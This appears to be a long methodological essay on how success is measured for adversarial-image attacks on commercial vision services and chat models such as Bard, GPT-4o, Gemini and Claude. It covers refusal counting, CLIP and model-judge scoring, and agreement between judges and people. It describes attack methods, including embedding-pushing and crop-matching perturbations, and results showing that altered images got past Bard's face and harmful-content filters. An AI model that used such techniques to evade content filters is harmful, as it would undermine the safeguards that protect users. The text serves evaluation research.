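A tester who checks 20 photographs separately at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. The tester can also miss a real change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on "shadow APIs", which are unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. At one of them, the replies attributed to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones. But the paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the samples it was given. An attack research team that buys access through such a service could also report results for a model it never tested.

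The two-sample test needs replies from the earlier date. If a team kept only its success rate, nobody can apply the test to its work later.

### Versions that customers can request

Google's Cloud Vision lets customers choose between versions, but only for a limited time. Setting the model to "builtin/latest" in a request selects the newest model before it becomes the default. In its *Service announcements* for October 2021, Google Cloud gave customers 90 days to try a new text recognition model this way and warned that the distribution of confidence scores would change. If a labelling model's scores shifted like this, the 50% threshold that Mao and colleagues used for Google would no longer exclude the same labels.

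In August 2024 Google Cloud announced a new model for label detection, the Cloud Vision function that most of the transfer tests used. Repeating one of the label detection tests from 2019 to 2023 would now mean testing a different model, even with the original images.

Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* record a similar update on 19 December 2024 to SafeSearch, the adult-content filter that Jia and colleagues attacked. Google kept the old model as the default for 90 days, and customers could request it as "builtin/legacy" for another 90 days. Researchers could therefore send the same pictures to both versions until about mid-June 2025. After such a period ends, the responses recorded in a paper may be the only remaining evidence of how the old model behaved.

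Release notes may not be enough to tell whether an API has changed. In *Model changes*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Cloud Vision user reported that the service no longer returned some objects it had located around June 2021. Someone replied that the release notes showed no change to the default model. The user gave no test images or counts, so the cause could have been an unannounced update or an ordinary difference between two requests.

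Chat-model providers offer snapshots, which are dated versions that a customer requests by name, such as the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. A request that uses a general name such as "GPT-4" may reach a different model after an update, as may a Clarifai request that omits the version. By using the snapshot name, another team can send the same images to the same version until the provider retires it.

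### What a snapshot may leave free to vary

Even if the model stays the same, the provider may change how it prepares uploaded images. Suppose the service starts halving the width and height of pictures, so that each new pixel is the average of four old ones. If the attack raised two of the four by 16 steps and lowered the other two by 16, the changes cancel out in the new pixel. Random changes of 16 steps would shrink to about 8. Shan and colleagues found in local tests that JPEG compression weakened their cloaks, although it harmed ordinary recognition more. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided the problem by using face pictures that were already aligned and the same size, which they list as a limitation.

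The provider may also add or adjust a filter that checks the image or the reply. A picture that the model would have misdescribed might then be refused, although the model has not changed. If a tester does not fix the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words, a new default can also change the attack's success rate.

A service can also contain a second model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a face recognition system that normally used MagFace but switched to a more robust model whenever MagFace's confidence was low. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of clean images went through both models. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace on clean photographs and much harder to mislead with cloaked ones. If a provider added a second model like this, tests on clean photographs could show no change even if the attack's success rate fell sharply.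 A fixed set of test images for detecting updates therefore needs to include adversarial images too.

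## Google Bard, 2023: scoring free-text descriptions and refusals

In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues sent 100 adversarial images to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, with the request "Describe this image". They report in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023) that Bard got the main object wrong in 22% of cases and refused 5% of the images. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same two figures, which match the original results table.

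Bard replied with a paragraph instead of a list of labels, so someone had to decide which descriptions were wrong and how to count replies that did not describe the image.

### Two attacks on Bard

Dong and colleagues picked the 100 images at random from the image set of a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks. They limited the change to each pixel value to 16 steps out of 255. They ran the tests from 10 to 15 September on a version of Bard that Google had last updated on 13 July. They chose image description partly because it depends little on how well a model follows instructions.

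Chat models that accept pictures usually work in two stages. A vision encoder turns the picture into an embedding, and a language model writes text based on it. The first attack, the image embedding attack, needs only encoders. If f₁ to f_N are the surrogate encoders and x_nat is the original photograph, it solves

$$\max_{x}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_i(x) - f_i(x_{nat}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_{nat} \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

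The attack pushes the picture's embedding as far as possible from the original's, in the hope that this will also disrupt Bard's encoder. The surrogates were the image classifier ViT-B/16 and the encoders of CLIP and BLIP-2, an open model that describes pictures.

The second attack used three complete open models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, and raised the probability that they would produce a chosen sentence. Dong and colleagues chose this over lowering the probability of the correct description because a picture has many correct descriptions, and a model steered away from one can still give another. They nevertheless scored these images by whether the description misidentified the main object, as in an untargeted attack.

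| Images sent to Bard | Main object wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 1% |
| Image embedding attack | 22% | 5% |
| Text description attack | 10% | 1% |

The 95% Wilson interval for the 22% success rate is 15% to 31%. Dong and colleagues suggest that the embedding attack did better because vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do, and Bard's language model was probably much larger than the open ones. The rate on clean images was 0%, so the 22% does not include ordinary mistakes, but the paper reports no random-noise control.

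A smaller test on 20 images weakly supports using several surrogates. Attacks using a single encoder misled Bard on at most one image, those using a pair on two or three, and the one using all three on four. The difference between one image and four could easily be chance.

### Reading a paragraph for errors

Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong. Invented details and errors in the number of objects, colour or background did not count. This is stricter than the rule on Cloud Vision, where any change in the top label counted as a success.

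In one of their examples, Bard correctly described an ostrich on a dirt road, then described the adversarial version as four people walking down the road. Most readers would score that pair the same way. The replies below are invented and show where readers could disagree about how to apply the rule.

| Possible reply to the ostrich image | Under the main-object rule |
|---|---|
| An ostrich crosses a dirt road beside two parked cars. | failure, because only a detail is invented |
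| A large bird stands on a dirt road. | probably a failure, although the bird has no name |
| An emu crosses a dirt road. | success if the species matters |
| A dirt road runs through dry grassland. | unclear, because the reply leaves out the ostrich |
| The image is blurry and abstract, in brown tones. | unclear, because the reply names no object |
| A group of people walks down a dirt road. | success |

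Vague replies matter most for the result on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Dong and colleagues attribute the attack's high success rate on GPT-4V to the model describing adversarial images vaguely, whereas Bing Chat refused to describe them. This suggests that they counted at least some vague replies as successes, although their rule requires a reply to name a wrong object. The two GPT-4V errors they print are more specific. The model took a group of antelopes for hands and a snail for "a face or figure".

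The paper does not say who read the descriptions, how many readers there were, or whether they knew which images were adversarial. It mentions "manual testing" only for a separate experiment on face photographs. It also does not explain how the readers chose the main object when a picture contained several. The 2016 Clarifai test left similar gaps.

An earlier paper with some of the same authors shows how much the success rate depends on which bad replies are counted. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also tested Bard with 100 images from the contest set, using the same three encoders and a perturbation budget of 16 intensity levels. It sorted the bad replies into misdescription (12%), "blindness" (27%) and refusal (4%), and illustrated the categories with example pictures. If no reply fell into two categories, the success rate was 12% for misdescriptions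 alone, 39% with blindness included and 43% with refusals included too. The later study has no category for blindness, so its 22% has no exact counterpart in these figures. The attacks also differed, since the earlier one ran for 10 iterations and the later one for 500.

*How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* (July 2023) tested Bard with questions about four groups of adversarial images and concluded that it failed to understand them. A few selected examples can show that such errors occur but not how often, whereas counting errors at least gives a figure that others can question.

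### Changing the wording, or asking again

The same image can draw different replies when the question changes. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, tested this on three open models. They made images meant to elicit the reply "unknown" and then asked other questions about them. Images made with a single prompt worked poorly with other prompts. Using several prompts while making the image helped, but the gain levelled off at about ten.

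Dong and colleagues had more success with Bard. They took the images that had misled it under "Describe this image", tried other wordings, such as a request for a brief description, and report that the images still misled it. One likely reason is that the image embedding attack uses no prompt, so its images cannot be tuned to one. Dong and colleagues give no count, though, and they retested only the successful images, so they might have missed some that Bard described correctly at first but that would have misled it under another wording.

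Random sampling causes a similar uncertainty. A success rate of 22% from one reply per image could mean that 22 of the 100 images always mislead the model, or that every image misleads it 22% of the time. If a tester sent all the images again, all 22 successes would recur in the first case, but only about five of them in the second. The retest with other wordings favours the first explanation, because chance successes would mostly have disappeared.

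Testers who ask several times also have to decide how to combine the replies. If an image misleads the model in 30% of replies, it has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Counting any wrong reply as a success would therefore more than double the reported rate for that image.

For untargeted attacks, Luo and colleagues count any reply that differs from the model's reply to the clean image as a success. This works for short, fixed answers, but a chat model that samples its words would probably reply differently if shown the same unaltered photograph twice, and the test would count that as a successful attack.

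### Three ways to count a refusal

A refusal gives the user neither a wrong description nor a correct one. Bard gave 22 wrong descriptions, 5 refusals and 73 right descriptions per 100 adversarial images, if every other reply was right. A model that also gave 22 wrong descriptions but refused 40 times would give only 38 right ones.

| How refusals count | 5 refusals | 40 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| As failures of the attack | 22/100 = 22% | 22/100 = 22% |
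| As successes of the attack | 27/100 = 27% | 62/100 = 62% |
| Removed from the total | 22/95 = 23% | 22/60 = 37% |

With 5 refusals, the choice moves the rate by at most five points, less than the sampling error of a 100-image test. With 40, the same replies support a claim that the attack usually fails and a claim that it usually works. In general, if W replies are wrong and F are refusals among n images, then

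$$\frac{W}{n} \;\le\; \frac{W}{n-F} \;\le\; \frac{W+F}{n}$$

and the gap between the two ends is F/n, the share of refusals.

Whether to count a refusal as a successful attack depends on the harm being studied. A wrong description may mislead someone who relies on the model to describe pictures, but that person will notice a refusal, so it makes sense to count refusals as failed attacks when studying this harm. An attacker who only wants to stop a service from processing certain pictures succeeds with either a wrong description or a refusal.

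Removing refusals assumes that the refused images would have misled the model as often as the rest, but they may be the most heavily distorted ones. If 30 of the 40 refused images would otherwise have produced a wrong description, the rate of wrong descriptions over all 100 images would have been 52%, compared with 37% when refusals are removed.

Dong and colleagues counted refusals as failures and reported them in a separate column, so readers can calculate all three rates. The choice hardly matters for Bard, but it does for another chat model they tested.

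### GPT-4V, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot

Dong and colleagues sent the 100 images from the embedding attack, unchanged, to three more chat models: Microsoft's Bing Chat, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and, on 13 October 2023, GPT-4V. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Chat model | Main object wrong | Refused | Refusals as successes | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 27% | 23% |
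| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 56% | 37% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 86% | 86% |

On the unaltered photographs, Bing Chat got 2% wrong and refused 1%, ERNIE Bot got 4% wrong, and GPT-4V made no errors.

Bing Chat looks more robust than GPT-4V if refusals are counted as failed attacks or excluded, and less robust if they are counted as successful attacks. According to Dong and colleagues, it refused images because it detected noise in them. Refusing protects it from being misled, but it also means that Bing Chat gave a usable description of at most 44 of the 100 images, compared with 55 for GPT-4V.

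The code page for *Attack Bard* (2023) lists 45%, 26% and 86% for the three models without their refusal rates, so readers who see only this shorter version of the result can miss the refusals.

Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four chatbots. If refusals count as failed attacks, Bard leads Bing Chat by four images, which is too few to separate the two. If refusals count as successful attacks, it leads by 29. ERNIE Bot is the least robust under every count, and its errors, such as describing a beetle as a town and a cup of coffee as a watch, are hard to dispute.

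A low rate may also reflect poorly matched surrogates, as in the Fawkes test on Face++.

### Bard's filters for faces and harmful images

Some of the refusals came from filters. Bard refused pictures of people with a message that it could not help with them yet, and answered some violent or pornographic images with "I can't process this file". Dong and colleagues note that these filters wrongly rejected some of the adversarial images.

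A filter may reject an adversarial image for the same reason that the model misdescribes it. In the paper's printed examples, Bard described a castle as two men and a panda's face as a woman's. If an altered image of a castle instead triggered the refusal message about people, the filter would have made much the same mistake, but the main-object rule would count the attack as a failure. The paper does not break down the five refusals by message.

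Dong and colleagues also attacked the filters directly. Bard was supposed to refuse photographs of faces, so they reversed the scoring and counted an attack as successful when Bard described one.

| Test of a filter | Images | Budget of 16 steps | Budget of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs, FFHQ set | 100 | 4% | 7% |
| Face photographs, LFW set | 100 | 8% | 38% |
| Violent, bloody or pornographic images | 100 | 36% | not reported |

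The paper concludes that attackers can easily evade both filters, but its face results at the usual perturbation budget do not support this, since the filter stopped 92% to 96% of the altered photographs. The evidence against the second filter is stronger, though the paper does not report how either filter handled unaltered images. Bard might have described some of the 36 harmful pictures even if they were unaltered, since Google's filter missed many such images in the 2019 test of cloud detectors.

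The scoring of harmful images has another gap. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation can make both the filter's decision and Bard's description wrong. If Bard let a violent picture through but described it as a landscape, the filter failed, but the user received no harmful description. They do not specify whether the 36% includes such cases.

### Scoring by text similarity

A program can score free text by measuring how similar a reply is to a chosen text. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) scored targeted attacks on six open models this way in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, and cited the lack of human labour as an advantage. They paired ImageNet photographs with random captions from another dataset as targets, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 out of 255. They asked models that take a question "what is the content of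 this image?"

Their measure, the CLIP score, compares the embeddings that a CLIP text encoder g gives to the reply r and the target text t. With both embeddings scaled to length one, it is

$$s(r,t) = g(r)^\top g(t)$$

Identical texts score 1. The researchers averaged the scores from five encoders.

The best query-free attack has an image generator draw the target caption, then alters the photograph until a surrogate encoder gives it an embedding close to the drawing's. The third column of scores shows the results after adding a query-based stage. The last column, calculated from the averages, gives the share of replies that would have to match the target text exactly to account for the query-free gain if all other scores stayed the same.

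| Open model | Unaltered photograph | Query-free attack | With queries added | Exact matches that would explain the query-free gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 | 55% |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 50% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 | 18% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 17% |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 | 3% |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 | 2% |

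The unaltered photographs score about 0.4 even though they are unrelated to the target captions. The attack raised LLaVA's score by only 0.012, to 0.400, which a reader might mistake for a 40% success rate without the score for unaltered photographs. Scores also depend on the encoder. For example, MiniGPT-4 scores 0.326 on unaltered photographs with one encoder and 0.470 with another.

An average score also doesn't show how often the attack succeeded. MiniGPT-4's gain of 0.105 could come from a few replies that match the target closely or from a slight shift in all of them. Telling these apart would require each image's score and a stated threshold.

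The figures with queries need more caution because the attack optimises almost the same quantity that the evaluation measures. It adjusts each image to raise the text similarity between the model's reply and the target, so some of the gain may come from replies that the encoder scores as similar but that do not convey the target's meaning to a person.

The two studies can score the same reply differently. Suppose the target is a sports car and the model describes a panda as a woman's face. Dong and colleagues' human readers would count this as a success, but the CLIP score would barely change, because it doesn't compare the reply with what the picture shows. Conversely, a reply that mentions both a panda and a sports car could get a high CLIP score, while a human reader might decide that the main object is still right. A refusal also gets a CLIP score, probably close to that of any unrelated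 sentence, and is averaged in with the other replies.

Anyone with the saved replies and the same encoders can reproduce the similarity scores. A human reader can recognise a wrong object however the model phrases it, but others can check the reader's judgements only if those judgements and the replies are public.

### The Bard of 2023

In February 2024, Google renamed Bard after its Gemini models, and users could already chat with one of them, Pro 1.0 (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). The Bard that Dong and colleagues tested is no longer available, and their paper identifies it only by the date of its last update, so nobody can repeat the 22% measurement.

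Later papers still cite the 22% result as evidence about current systems. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) mentions it in a summary of the Bard study and concludes that sophisticated closed models "remain vulnerable". That may be true, but the claim needs newer evidence.

Dong and colleagues published adversarial images from the embedding attack with their code, so other researchers can send them to newer models. In 2025, Li and colleagues instead reran the attack method on GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude.

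## GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, 2025: keyword matching and a model judge

In March 2025 Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, described 95 of 100 adversarial images in terms similar to its description of a picture the attackers had chosen. When they scored the same images with hand-written keywords, the success rate fell to 82%, 54% or 13%, depending on how many keywords the description had to match. A language model made the comparisons under both methods, so the results also depend on that model's accuracy.

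### The attack and the test

The method, M-Attack, starts from a source photograph and a target photograph whose content the service should report. At each step it takes a random crop of each and changes the source's pixels so that several CLIP encoders give the two crops more similar embeddings. Li and colleagues matched crops because they found that the perturbations in failed attacks looked almost uniform and lacked clear details of the target.

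They used 100 source photographs from the 2017 contest set that Dong and colleagues used for Bard, with the same budget of 16 steps out of 255. The main comparison covers GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The paper also claims success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o1. An appendix repeats the test with 1,000 images.

The attack is targeted, so it succeeds only if the model's description fits the target photograph. Li and colleagues measured the fit with keyword matching and a model judge.

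### Keyword matching, step by step

1. A person writes a few keywords for each target photograph.
2. The tester sends the adversarial image to the service and saves its description.
3. GPT-4o compares the description with the keywords. A description can match a keyword by expressing the same idea in other words.
4. The image's score is the share of its keywords that match, and the attack succeeds if the score reaches a cut-off of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0.

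Suppose the target photograph shows a dog leaping for a frisbee on a beach, and its keywords are "dog", "frisbee" and "beach". The source photograph shows a teapot. If the service describes the altered teapot as "A dog runs along the shore", two of the three keywords match, because "shore" counts as "beach", and the score is 0.67. The attack succeeds at cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.5 and fails at 1.0. With three keywords, these cut-offs require one, two and three matches respectively.

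The keyword list serves the same purpose as the label mappings that Mao and colleagues wrote for cloud services, but it is written for a single picture instead of a class. Its quality depends on the person who wrote it. If that person had chosen "dog", "jumping" and "summer" for the same photograph, the description above would match only one of the three keywords and fail at the 0.5 threshold.

### The similarity score, step by step

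Li and colleagues call their other measure the attack success rate, or ASR. It needs no keywords:

1. The service describes the target photograph.
2. The same service describes the adversarial image.
3. The judge reads the two descriptions, without seeing either picture, and returns a similarity score between 0 and 1.
4. The attack succeeds if the score is above 0.3.

In the example, the service might describe the target as "A dog leaps to catch a frisbee on a beach." The judge compares this with "A dog runs along the shore" and might return 0.7, which counts as a success.

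Using the service's own description of the target image as the reference keeps the judge from marking differences in vocabulary as failures. If a service always calls a frisbee a "toy", it will do so for both the target and the adversarial image. But a mistaken description of the target also becomes the standard. If the service described the target's dog as a fox, an adversarial image described as a fox would count as a perfect match.

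The judge's instructions are to ignore fine details and to give roughly 0.3 to 0.5 to texts that share a general theme but describe different things. Descriptions of the same subject score about 0.5 or higher. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore accepts many descriptions that the instructions class as related but not very similar.

The descriptions and scores below are invented to show how the two measures can disagree.

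| Description of the altered teapot | Keywords matched | Succeeds at keyword cut-offs | Possible similarity score | Counts toward ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog catches a frisbee by the sea. | 3 of 3 | 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.9 | yes |
| A dog runs along the shore. | 2 of 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.7 | yes |
| A dog sleeps on a sofa. | 1 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.4 | yes |
| A cat chases a ball across a lawn. | none | none | 0.4 | yes |
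| A teapot stands on a table. | none | none | 0.0 | no |

The fourth description gets the animal, the toy and the place wrong. A judge could still score it above 0.3 for sharing a theme with the target, an animal playing outdoors. A refusal would probably score close to zero and count as a failed attack under both measures.

### How far the rule moves the result

Li and colleagues compared M-Attack with several earlier methods. The strongest was AnyAttack, which also matches images to images and relies on large-scale pretraining.

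| Attack | Service | Keywords, 0.25 | Keywords, 0.5 | Keywords, 1.0 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| M-Attack | Gemini 2.0 | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| M-Attack | Claude 3.5 | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |
| AnyAttack | GPT-4o | 44% | 20% | 4% | 42% |
| AnyAttack | Gemini 2.0 | 46% | 21% | 5% | 48% |
| AnyAttack | Claude 3.5 | 25% | 13% | 1% | 23% |

The choice of photographs cannot explain the spread in the first row, because the 95% Wilson interval is 89% to 98% for the ASR and 8% to 21% for the strictest keyword rate. At least 13 of the GPT-4o images counted as successes by similarity even though their descriptions fell below the lowest keyword cut-off, as with the cat on the lawn. At least 82 counted as successes even though their descriptions missed at least one keyword.

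The strictest cut-off may be too strict for most purposes. A person shown only the description "A dog runs along the shore" would agree that the attack had made the service describe the wrong picture, even without the frisbee. But the 13% measures how often an attacker can control the whole content of the description, which the 95% does not. An attacker who wants the service to report a dog with a frisbee on a beach needs more control than one who only wants it to report a dog.

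M-Attack beats AnyAttack under every rule, which supports the paper's claim to have improved on earlier methods, but the size of the improvement depends on the rule. On GPT-4o the lead is 53 points by ASR and 9 points at the strictest keyword cut-off. On Claude 3.5 the lead is six points by ASR, or six images, and whether chance could produce that gap depends on how many images both attacks succeeded on.

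Comparisons between services are less reliable. M-Attack's ASR is 17 points higher on GPT-4o than on Gemini 2.0, but the gap in keyword matching at the 0.5 threshold is only one point. The discrepancy may come from the judging, since the similarity score compares each service's descriptions only with one another, and services differ in how long and how general their descriptions are. GPT-4o also judged its own descriptions. The scores for Claude 3.5 are well below those for the other two services in all four columns.

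### The 1,000-image test

Writing keywords for 1,000 photographs would take a lot of work, so the larger test uses only the similarity score, with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9. If s_i is the score of image i and τ the cut-off, the success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i > \tau\}$$

where the term in bold is 1 if the score is above the cut-off and 0 otherwise. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

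| Similarity above | AnyAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 6% |

At the cut-off used for the headline result, M-Attack's rate on the larger set is 87%, with an interval of 85% to 89%. This is below both the 95% from the smaller set and the "over 90%" in the paper's title. The 100 photographs in the smaller set may have been slightly easier than average.

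The lenient cut-off of 0.3 helps the weaker attack, AnyAttack, more. About four-fifths of AnyAttack's successes at that cut-off scored below 0.5, compared with under a third of M-Attack's. M-Attack succeeds about twice as often as AnyAttack at 0.3, and more than seven times as often at 0.5.

Later papers do not agree on the cut-off. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) calls 0.5 the standard value. It also tests 0.9, and at that cut-off its own attack succeeds on GPT-4o 20.6% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the best alternative. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) plots results for two attacks on 19 models at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, keep 0.3 but count a score of exactly 0.3 as a success, whereas Li and colleagues require more than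 0.3. Judges tend to return round numbers, so this difference could change whether some images count as successes.

The average similarity score needs no cut-off. It equals the success rate averaged over all possible cut-offs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ASR}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

This avoids the argument over 0.3 and 0.5, but an average of 0.5 could mean that every description was half right or that half were perfect. The full curve distinguishes the two cases.

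### The Bard attack under the new rules

Li and colleagues also tested the method (called SSA-CWA in later papers) that Dong and colleagues had used against Bard. Its ASR was 9% on GPT-4o, 4% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5. Dong and colleagues had reported 22% on Bard and 45% on GPT-4V in 2023. Both tests used the same kind of source photographs and the same budget, so the lower rates look like evidence that Google's and OpenAI's models had become harder to mislead.

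The numbers do not support that conclusion, because the 2023 and 2025 tests defined success differently. In 2023, an attack succeeded if the model named any wrong main object. Bard's description of an ostrich as four people on a road would have counted as a failure in 2025, when the description had to match a target photograph, unless that photograph showed people on a road. When Liu and colleagues tested one set of images on Clarifai, 76% produced a wrong answer and 18% produced the target.

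The attack's objective also has to change, from pushing a picture's embedding away from the original to pulling it towards a particular picture. People presumably read Bard's descriptions in 2023, while a model scored the 2025 descriptions. Scoring the 2025 replies as untargeted attacks, under the main-object rule, would make the two tests more comparable, though the services would still differ.

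Mismatched files can also lower such a baseline's score. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a follow-up from the same research group, that the SSA-CWA program reads its input files in alphabetical order, so "10" comes before "2". A tester who assumed numerical order would compare most of the outputs with the wrong target photographs and record almost no successes. Zhao and colleagues matched each output with its intended target, but it is unclear whether this was done in the 2025 test.

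### What unrelated pictures score

A model judge might score any two descriptions as somewhat similar. Li and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to describe the unaltered source photographs and score those descriptions against the unrelated target photographs.

The weakest attack in their comparison, AttackVLM, gives a rough estimate of how often images succeed by accident. AttackVLM is the name later papers use for the 2023 attack that Zhao, Pang and colleagues tested on six open models. Its images barely affected the three commercial services, so most of the descriptions presumably still fitted the source photographs. Its ASR was 0% to 2%, and 4% to 9% of its images reached the lowest keyword cut-off. If those few successes were all accidental, accidents would account for very little of M-Attack's 95% on GPT-4o, and for perhaps a sixth to a quarter of its 31% on Claude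 3.5 at the lowest keyword cut-off.

Later work reports similar results for the similarity score. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses 0.5 as its main cut-off but also gives results at 0.3 for six commercial models. Four weak attacks had success rates between 0% and 9%, and average similarities between 0.02 and 0.06, so two unrelated descriptions usually score close to zero. This is a better baseline than that of the CLIP score Zhao, Pang and colleagues used in 2023, which gave unrelated texts about 0.4.

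The lowest keyword cut-off is easier to reach by accident, because one match in three is enough and a keyword such as "person" or "water" fits many photographs. In the 2026 test by Zhao and colleagues, 13% to 17% of AttackVLM's images reached it, although the attack's ASR was only 0% to 3%. The share reaching the cut-off was roughly twice as high as in 2025, and both the services and the judge had changed in between. None of the AttackVLM images matched all the keywords, so images almost never reach the strictest cut-off by accident.

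Weak attacks are an imperfect control for strong ones. When a strong attack narrowly fails, the chat model may give a vague description, such as "a blurred scene with an animal", which a judge might rate as similar to many targets. Testers can measure this without sending more images. With 100 adversarial images, they can score each description against the 99 targets that its image was not aimed at. The share of those 9,900 pairs that score above 0.3 estimates how often a description matches by accident.

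### The manual check

Li and colleagues checked 20% of the outputs by hand, which is more than many of the earlier tests did, but they do not report how often the people and the model disagreed. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 95 successes a person would have accepted, though the check could have caught an obviously broken judge, such as one that gave every pair 0.8.

Twenty per cent of 100 images is only 20 images, too few to pin down the judge's error rate for a single result. Even if the checker had agreed with the judge on all 20, the Wilson interval for that rate would run from 0% to 16%. Full agreement on 60 images pooled from the three services would lower the upper limit to 6%, assuming the judge reads all three services' outputs equally well.

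It also matters which outputs people check. If nearly all the images from an attack succeed, a random sample contains hardly any failures, so it gives little information about whether the judge counts failures as successes.

### How well model judges agree with people

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran a larger check on a later attack, with the same similarity measure and the 0.3 cut-off. Three people, who did not know the judge's verdicts, labelled 300 adversarial outputs. The people accepted 77.7% of them as successes and the model accepted 79.3%. They agreed on 93.7%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. These percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts:

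| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge: success | 226 | 12 |
| Model judge: failure | 7 | 55 |

The two totals are close partly because the judge's errors cancel out. The judge rejected 7 of the 233 outputs that the people accepted, or 3%. It accepted 12 of the 67 that they rejected, or 18%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 29%. Most outputs in the sample were successes, so these 12 mistakes hardly affected the overall rate.

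They would matter more for an attack that usually fails. Let t be the success rate that people would find, h the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The reported rate is then

$$R = h\,t + f\,(1-t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{R-f}{h-f}$$

With h = 0.97 and f = 0.18, M-Attack's 29% on Claude 3.5 would correspond to a true rate of about 14%. With f = 0.01, which is closer to what AttackVLM's images got, it would stay at about 29%. The right value of f is probably somewhere in between, because M-Attack's failures on Claude 3.5 are likely to include both barely affected descriptions and half-changed ones. The correction would make little difference to the 95% on GPT-4o, where there were so few failures that wrongly accepted ones could add only a point or two unless the judge accepted most of them.

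These error rates come from one study, which used outputs from its own attack. Other studies have tested model judges on related tasks. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) compared a model judge with two graduate students who rated 200 captions of video clips. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the captions in the same order, was 0.82 for how well the captions described the sound and 0.73 for the picture. The students saw only text, as did the judge in the M-Attack test.

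*Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) reports less encouraging results from asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether particular verbs described 100 images. Both models accepted more verbs than the human labels supported, and their answers differed noticeably. A judge with that tendency would raise attack success rates, but checking a single verb leaves less room for partial similarity than comparing two full descriptions.

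Some reported validations involve no people. *VisInject* (2026), a study of adversarial images meant to insert a chosen phrase into a model's reply, describes calibrating its judge, a DeepSeek model, against a "human" labeller that was in fact another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing two models is useful because a large disagreement would signal a problem. But both could make the same mistake, such as counting a shared theme as a match, so their agreement doesn't establish that the judge is accurate.

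### When the judge changes

The judge in Li and colleagues' test was a hosted model that OpenAI can update or withdraw, just as providers can change the services it was judging. If a later team gets a different rate with the same attack, the cause could be a change in the target service, the judge or both.

*Beyond Random Starts* (2026) measured how much changing the judge can affect scores by having Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra score the same 36,000 pairs of descriptions. The two sets of scores were highly correlated (0.937), but GPT-6.1 Terra's were 0.116 higher on average.

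If one judge always scored exactly 0.116 higher than the other, their scores would still have a correlation of 1. But the success rate depends on a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the more generous judge would accept everything that the stricter one scored above 0.384. In Li and colleagues' 1,000-image test on GPT-4o, about a quarter of M-Attack's images scored between 0.3 and 0.5. A judge that was 0.1 or 0.2 stricter could have counted many of them as failures instead of successes, even with the same images and the same GPT-4o descriptions.

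The choice of judge can also change how much better one attack appears than another. *Beyond Random Starts* compares two ways of starting the same attack. Its improved start raised the average score by the same amount under both judges, but it raised the success rate less under the more lenient one. That judge had already counted most images from the ordinary start as successes, so fewer failures were left to convert.

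Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge descriptions from earlier services and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge those from the newest ones, with a cut-off of 0.3 throughout. Differences between the older and newer services in their results may therefore partly reflect the change of judge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that both the similarity score and the keywords only approximate whether a reply conveys the target's content.

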